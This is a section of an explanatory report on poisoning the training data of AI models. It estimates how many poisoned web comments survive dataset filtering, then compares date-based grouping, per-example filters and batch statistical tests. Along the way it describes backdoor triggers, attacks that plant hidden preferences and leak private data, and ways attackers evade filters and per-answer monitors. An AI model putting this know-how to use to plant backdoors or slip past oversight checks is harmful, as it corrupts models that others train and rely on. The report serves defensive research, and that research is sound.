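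The study's HALFLIFE analysis estimates how many will. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that the comment is still there after software has collected the page and extracted its text, and that the page passes the developer's filters. The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They then replaced existing comments in their copies with poisoned questions and answers, about 38 words long on average, and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. For every million pages an attacker might try, their estimates give these numbers:

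| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 4% of the comments the attacker manages to post survive. The final share is 0.13% of all pages, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

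The filters judge whole pages, and a short comment barely changes a page. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones, a difference that the researchers don't consider significant. Removing duplicate documents had no effect, probably because the rest of each page was unique. A search for passages repeated across pages would be more likely to find the poisoned comments, unless the attacker used a language model to write a different comment each time.

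Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their "sudo" backdoor. To get that many poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages that accept comments. These estimates hold only if one short comment has as much effect as one of Souly's documents, which contained at least 400 random tokens. The researchers didn't test this, and their own training experiments used comments that favoured one brand over another.

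Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. In one test, 65% of the claims favouring a brand survived, but only 1.2% of the gibberish did. Harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but the trigger word meant to activate them survived only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting would therefore disrupt many backdoors but leave most of the propaganda in place.

The attack also depends on how a website displays other people's content. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because the software doesn't extract their text.

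All these figures come from simulations, since posting real poison could have harmed people. The estimate of 3.4% may be too high, because some websites block automated comments in ways the researchers couldn't see. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account. Other developers may also collect and filter pages differently.

Grouping pages by website helps little against this attack, because each site may contain just one poisoned comment. The researchers suggest treating comments separately from the main text, being more cautious with pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to find newly added text.

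### Grouping by time

An attacker who uses many sources may still act within a short period, so the developer can group examples by date instead of by source. Suppose the pool of one million examples built up evenly over two years, and the attacker added all 1,000 poisoned examples in one week. That week contains about 10,600 examples and has a z of 9.7, compared with 1 for the whole pool. If the attacker spread the poison evenly over the two years, each week would contain about ten poisoned examples and have a z of 0.1.

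Honest data also changes from week to week as people write about different subjects. If honest weekly averages vary by 0.05 standard deviations, z for the attacked week falls from 9.7 to 1.9. Grouping by time therefore works best with a feature that changes little with the news.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses dates to limit the damage from poisoning rather than to detect it. It describes an attack by its *earliness*, how long before the end of data collection it started, and its *duration*, the time between the first and last poisoned examples. An attacker can easily create more accounts or examples, but can't go back and start earlier.

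One method trains a separate classifier on each month of data and takes a vote among the most recent ones. Suppose 24 monthly models vote on a headline's category, and 17 predict "politics" and seven predict "world news". An attack that started four months ago can affect only the latest four models. Even if all four switched from "politics" to "world news", "politics" would still win 13 to 11. This guarantee holds however many poisoned examples the attacker adds in those four months. A five-month attack could tie the vote.

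Training each model on several months of data weakens the protection, because each month then affects several models. If every model uses three months, a two-month attack can reach four models instead of two.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost news headlines, published in 41 categories between 2012 and 2017. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes, without running any attacks. The task was difficult, since a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time.

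The method suits a small classifier that a company already updates every month. For a large language model, training 24 separate models from scratch would be expensive, and there is no simple way to take a majority vote on long written answers. The vote also does not protect against an attacker who has been adding poison for longer than the period the 24 models cover.

All of this depends on reliable dates. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't set the dates directly, though they can choose when to act. That assumption is reasonable when a company records the creation time of its users' data, or when a news site assigns its own publication dates. It is much less reasonable when the date comes from the person who wrote the page or from a supplier's file, because an attacker can enter an earlier one.

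The safest date is usually when the developer first saw the text, because an outsider can't backdate it. This date is less informative for text that already existed when collection began, since all of it gets the same date. The developer also has to date each passage, not just the page. Otherwise, a poisoned comment posted yesterday under a 2019 article would look seven years old.

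## How do batch tests compare with filtering single examples?

Grouping examples by supplier, website or date helps only if some groups contain a larger share of poison than others. A developer who can't find such a group can filter the examples one at a time. A filter can catch poison that is far too rare for a batch test to detect, but only if each poisoned example is noticeably unusual. If the poisoned examples look ordinary individually, a batch test can still detect them, provided there are enough of them.

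The three main kinds of filter are rules and word counts, language models used as judges, and scores that compare each example with the rest of the data.

### Rules and word counts

The simplest filter is a fixed rule, such as removing every answer that contains a web address. It takes almost no compute to run, but it catches only the signs that its author thought of.

Word counts can find signs that nobody listed. *Phantom Transfer*, a study of poisoned fine-tuning data that its researchers published in February 2026 and later revised, includes a filter that calculates this ratio for every word:

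ratio = (the word's share of all words in the delivery) / (its share of all words in the reference set)

The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that the filter would remove at most 5% of a clean dataset.

In the delivery of 10,000 pairs, 200 poisoned ones combine "sudo" with "Good luck!". If one honest question in 1,000 contains "sudo", the word appears about ten times in an equally large reference set and about 210 times in the delivery. The ratio is 21, so the filter would probably remove all 210 pairs, including ten honest ones. The ratio for "luck" is only about 2, which is probably too low to attract attention. If the attacker had chosen a combination of common words as the trigger, no single word would have stood out.

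### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads each example and decides whether to keep it. *Phantom Transfer* tested two versions. The basic judge reads up to 1,000 examples, lists any suspicious themes, and then checks every example against that list. The "oracle" judge receives a full description of the attack, including its target, which no real buyer would have. Its results therefore show what a filter could do under ideal conditions. The word-count filter also had an oracle version, which used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference.

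Both basic filters caught every poisoned example when tested on a standard backdoor, in which each poisoned example contained the nonsense word "BadMagick". The word-count filter removed nothing else, while the judge also removed 6% of the other examples, which the researchers describe as misaligned for other reasons.

Judges can also catch poison that word counts miss. In one dataset, examples about Israeli dishes changed the model's behaviour more widely. The oracle judge caught all of the poisoned examples, while the oracle word-count filter caught none.

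### Spectral signatures, step by step

The third kind of filter looks for examples that differ from the rest. The best-known method is *spectral signatures*, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018 for models that sort pictures into classes. It works like this:

1. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. For every example with a given label, the developer records the numbers in the model's last layer before its answer.
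3. The developer subtracts the average of these numbers, so that a typical example is close to zero.
4. A standard calculation called *singular value decomposition* finds the direction in which the examples are most spread out.
5. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores, does the same for every other label, and trains a new model on what remains.

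Suppose ten pictures have the label "coat", and the model's last layer gives two numbers for each. The eight honest pictures are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and the two poisoned ones are at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). After subtracting it, the squares add up to 4 for the first number and 44 for the second, so the pictures are most spread out along the second. Each picture's score is the square of its second number after the subtraction. The poisoned pictures each score 16 and the honest ones score 0, 1 or 4, so removing the two highest-scoring pictures removes both poisoned ones and no honest ones.

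The method fails if something harmless causes more spread than the poison does. Suppose the honest pictures at 1 and −1 were at 6 and −6 instead, perhaps because some coats are much darker than others. The squares for the first number would then add up to 144, so the method would measure along that direction. The poisoned pictures would score zero and pass.

The developer also has to decide how many examples to remove. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) removed the 15% with the highest scores. A filter that always removes a fixed share takes as much from a clean delivery as from a poisoned one, so the buyer can't use it to tell whether there was any poison.

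### Activation clustering, SPECTRE and ASSET

*Activation clustering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same numbers from the last layer. It splits the examples with each label into two groups and removes the smaller one if the groups separate clearly. Poisoned pictures may form their own group because the model classifies them by the trigger instead of by what they show. But clean pictures can also form two groups, such as light coats and dark ones.

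*SPECTRE* (Hayase and colleagues, 2021) accounts for harmless spread. It estimates the average and spread of the honest examples with robust statistics, which a few outliers can't distort much, then rescales the data so that honest examples are about equally spread out in every direction. Any direction with more spread than that may indicate poison. Jain and Orlitsky similarly compared observed with expected variation to find corrupt batches.

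*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate detector with a small set of clean examples. Training alternates between lowering a loss on the clean examples and raising the same loss on the suspect data. Honest examples in the suspect data resemble the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. The effect of the second step remains for the poisoned examples, which end up with a high loss.

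If poison is rare, clean examples dominate the second step and the difference shrinks. ASSET therefore uses a simpler detector to pick the most suspicious examples in each mini-batch, and raises the loss only on those. It chooses the final cut-off by setting aside the half of the data with the highest losses and fitting a bell curve to the other half. It then removes every example that lies far outside the curve. This works only if no more than half of the data is poisoned.

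All four methods use statistics from the whole group, but they produce a list of examples to remove, not a verdict on the delivery.

### How well these scores work

Pan and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images, using seven backdoor attacks. Each cell of the table gives the share of poisoned images the method caught, followed by the share of clean images it wrongly removed.

| Attack (poisoned share) | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Activation clustering | ASSET |
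|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (5%) | 96% / 2.9% | 97% / 0.3% | 91% / 40% | 99.5% / 0.6% |
| Slight warping (10%) | 0.6% / 17% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 42% | 91% / 8% |
| Faint pattern, correct labels (0.05%) | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 34% | 92% / 0.3% |
| Average of seven attacks | 52% / 3.6% | 68% / 3.1% | 49% / 32% | 96% / 1.5% |

The older methods did well against the visible patch but almost completely missed the warped pictures. ASSET was much more consistent, though it had an advantage over spectral signatures and activation clustering because it also used 1,000 clean pictures. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced ASSET.

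The share of poison caught can be misleading, because what remains may still be enough for the attack. Pan and colleagues found that 30 poisoned pictures could give the attack a success rate above 30%. If 10,000 of the 50,000 pictures are poisoned, a filter has to catch more than 99.7% of them to leave fewer than 30. When 10,000 pictures were poisoned with the visible patch, spectral signatures left 817 of them and ASSET left seven. When only 25 pictures were poisoned, spectral signatures missed all of them and ASSET missed none.

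The older filters were also less reliable when the developer fine-tuned an existing model, which is closer to what a company that buys fine-tuning data does. Across four attacks, activation clustering caught 30% of the poison on average, spectral signatures 47%, SPECTRE 70% and ASSET 97%. Pan's group explains that the existing model's knowledge makes poisoned and clean pictures harder to separate by the values they produce in the model's last layer.

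Several attacks at once cause further problems. Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in the same copy of CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the pictures. Of the existing defences they tested, spectral signatures worked best, but three of the backdoors still succeeded almost every time. Their own method, BaDLoss, records how each example's loss changes over the first 30 passes through the data, then removes the 40% of examples whose loss histories differ most from those of 250 trusted examples. This reduced the attacks' average success rate to 8%, but it also removed at least a third of the clean pictures.

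Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *Phantom Transfer* notes that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attacks could beat defences against data poisoning on simple classification tasks, in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2022). "Sanitization" here means filtering.

### Poison that looks ordinary

Pan's group argues that a perfect filter must exist if poisoned examples never occur naturally in clean data. That assumption is reasonable for pictures with an artificial patch, but it doesn't hold for a correct answer that ends with "Good luck!", because honest writers produce such answers too. *Phantom Transfer* presents a much more extreme case of this problem.

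In one attack, a language model that favours a certain target, such as the United Kingdom, writes short answers to ordinary questions. The attackers discard every answer that refers to the target, openly or indirectly. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching concise answers. The researchers trained four models on such datasets and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite country, religion, president or historical leader. The models named the attackers' target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean versions of the data.

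The filters that had worked perfectly on "BadMagick" caught almost none of this poison:

| Filter | Share of the poison caught, across four targets |
|---|---|
| Word counts, basic | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word counts, oracle | 4.3–5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% |

Filtering barely weakened the attack. The models named the target 56% of the time when the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random, as a control, and 48% of the time when they filtered with the oracle judge. Having another model reword every answer worked best, but the models still named the target 36% of the time.

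The paper reports that the attack survived 11 defences, counting the random control. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE also failed, but the test put them at a disadvantage. All three methods need most examples to be clean so that poisoned ones stand out, and every example in these datasets was poisoned. The researchers also ran them on general-purpose text embeddings instead of representations from a model trained on the poisoned data.

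A wholly poisoned delivery is a problem for any filter that isn't nearly perfect. If the filter removes half of the examples, the buyer is left with a smaller delivery that is still wholly poisoned, and the strength of the attack depends on the percentage of poison. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attackers therefore can't hide the poison by diluting it without weakening the attack.

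Filters also performed poorly on poison that makes up a small share of the data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a contributor who wants the finished model to reveal other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.8% of those questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

The filters had to find 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. The best filter, an anomaly detector applied only to the answers, caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (an F1 score of 0.378). The same detector caught none when applied only to the questions. A language-model judge caught 4%, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it did no better than choosing at random.

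Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the anomaly detectors, which may have discarded useful evidence. The rates they report for one detector imply that only about five distinct poisoned questions remained. If so, the 100 poisoned examples repeated each question about 20 times. A test on the whole dataset could have counted those repetitions, although an attacker could avoid them by varying the wording.

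A test on the average score would have been little help here. If poisoned examples score one standard deviation above clean ones, 100 poisoned examples in 5,140 give a z of 1.4. The developer would do much better by testing each contributor separately. If one account had supplied the 100 poisoned examples and nothing else, z for that account would be 10.

Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in pointwise defences of LLM finetuning APIs*, showed more generally that harmless variations in a model's answers can carry hidden information past a monitor that judges each answer separately.

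### Adding up weak signals

A signal too weak to identify individual poisoned examples can still identify a poisoned batch. Suppose a classifier gives a certain label to 20% of clean examples and 30% of poisoned ones. The label would be a poor filter, because removing every example that has it would discard 20% of the clean examples and leave 70% of the poisoned ones.

Suppose the buyer counts the labels in a delivery of 400 examples. A clean delivery should contain about 80, and a wholly poisoned one about 120. The standard deviation of the count in clean deliveries is √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 8. The two expected counts are therefore five standard deviations apart, and a clean delivery would almost never reach 120 by chance.

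The earlier formula, z = αd√n, gives the same answer. The label's rate differs by 10 percentage points and its standard deviation among clean examples is 40 points, so d is 0.25. With α = 1 and n = 400, z is 5.

The next table compares filters and batch tests for scores of different quality. The filter removes every example that scores above a threshold, which is set so that 1% of clean examples are removed. The calculation assumes that clean and poisoned scores follow bell curves of the same width.

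| d | Poison the filter catches | z: 400 examples, all poisoned | z: 10,000 examples, 2% poisoned | z: 10 million examples, 250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 9% | 20 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 6 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100 | 10 | 0.4 |

With a weak score, only the batch test is useful, and only if the delivery contains a lot of poison. With a strong score, the filter can find most of the 250 poisoned documents in a pool of 10 million, while a batch test has almost no chance of detecting them. At d = 3, the filter would miss about 63, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant Souly's backdoor. It would also remove about 100,000 clean documents, which may be acceptable for a large web corpus.

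*Phantom Transfer* includes a classifier roughly as good as the 400-example calculation requires. The researchers trained it on known poison to sort examples into five classes: clean, or poisoned in favour of one of four targets. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is roughly 30% according to the main text and 40% according to an appendix. The researchers used it as a filter, removing every example it didn't label clean. A model trained on the remaining data still named the target 34%, 56% and 36% of the time for three of the targets, and never for the fourth.

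The paper didn't use the classifier to judge whole datasets, so the claim that 400 examples would be enough is only a calculation. The paper also doesn't give the rate at which each label appears on clean and poisoned data, and those rates could be better or worse than 20% and 30%.

The calculation also needs a clean reference that closely matches the delivery. The researchers had one because they could run the same model on the same questions without the instruction to favour the target, which a buyer usually can't do. If the standard deviation of the label's rate across honest suppliers were five percentage points, the poisoned delivery would be less than two standard deviations from normal. Even if honest suppliers didn't vary, estimating the clean rate from another 400 examples would reduce z from 5 to about 3.5.

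Some of the paper's figures show how an unmatched comparison can mislead. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset but no more than 1.2% of any poisoned one, so a buyer who rejected the dataset with the most flagged examples would have rejected the clean one. The rates weren't comparable because the judge made a new list of suspicious themes for each dataset.

A filter's alarms can still be a reason to look more closely at a delivery. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations. They argue that one flagged example is enough to trigger an investigation. However, at their lowest poison level, about 3%, two of the three conversations with the highest rating were harmless.

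### Evidence that no single example contains

A batch can also be suspicious because it lacks certain words. The *Phantom Transfer* attack uses about 100 search patterns to discard answers that refer to its target. When the target is the United Kingdom, these patterns cover words such as "British", "Parliament" and "sterling". An unpoisoned dataset of the same size would normally contain some of those words.

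Suppose "British" appears in one honest answer in 1,000. A delivery of 50,000 honest answers should contain about 50 that use the word, and it would practically never contain none by chance. The buyer doesn't need to know the target in advance. Even after a Bonferroni correction for checking 10,000 words, the complete absence of a word expected at least 13 times would be significant.

No per-example filter can use a word's absence as evidence of poisoning, because there is no example to remove. The paper's word-count filter flags only words that are too common, so it would also miss a word that never appears. The study did not include a test for missing words. Such a test could wrongly flag an honest supplier who may have a good reason to avoid a subject, and an attacker could evade it by putting neutral references to the target back in.

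### The approaches side by side

This table's ranges for how much good data is lost come from Pan's tests on images and the *Phantom Transfer* tests on text, so they aren't directly comparable.

| | Batch test | Rules and word counts | Language-model judge | Scores that compare examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | One for the whole delivery | One per example | One per example | One per example |
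| Reference needed | Clean data that closely matches an honest delivery | A list of known signs, or normal word rates | None, though knowing the attack helps | Mostly clean data; ASSET also needs a clean set (1,000 examples in the tests) |
| Rare poison | Weak, unless one source supplied most of it | Good if the poison contains an unusual word | Good if the harm is visible in the text | Varies widely by method and attack |
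| Wholly poisoned delivery | Strong | Poor if every example looks ordinary | Poor if every example looks ordinary | Poor, because there is no honest majority |
| Good data lost | None if the delivery passes, all of it if the buyer rejects it | 0–4% | 0–8% | 0–47% |
| Cost | Low for simple counts, higher for embeddings or classifiers | Very low | At least one model call per example | Usually requires training a model on the suspect data |

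The amount of good data lost depends on what the buyer does after an alarm. Rejecting the delivery with 200 "Good luck!" pairs removes all the poison but also 9,800 good pairs. A filter that caught the same 200 pairs by looking for "sudo" would lose about ten good pairs. If the whole delivery is poisoned, rejecting it loses no good data, while a filter has to find every example separately.

A batch test's need for a reference affects the choice as much as the amount of poison does. A judge can filter the first delivery from a new supplier, but a batch test may have nothing suitable to compare that delivery with. A buyer who uses batch tests also has to allow for false alarms over many deliveries. Neither approach is safe from an attacker who knows exactly how it works, though a secret element, such as the key in a keyed test, could make either harder to evade.

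These comparisons combine results from different experiments, because neither *Phantom Transfer* nor Furukawa and Oprea's study directly compares a batch test with a per-example filter on the same language-model data. *Phantom Transfer* comes closest. Its basic judge must classify the whole dataset as poisoned or not before it filters any examples. But *Phantom Transfer* measures the judge's success by the examples it removed and the behaviour of the models trained afterwards, not by whether that first classification was correct.
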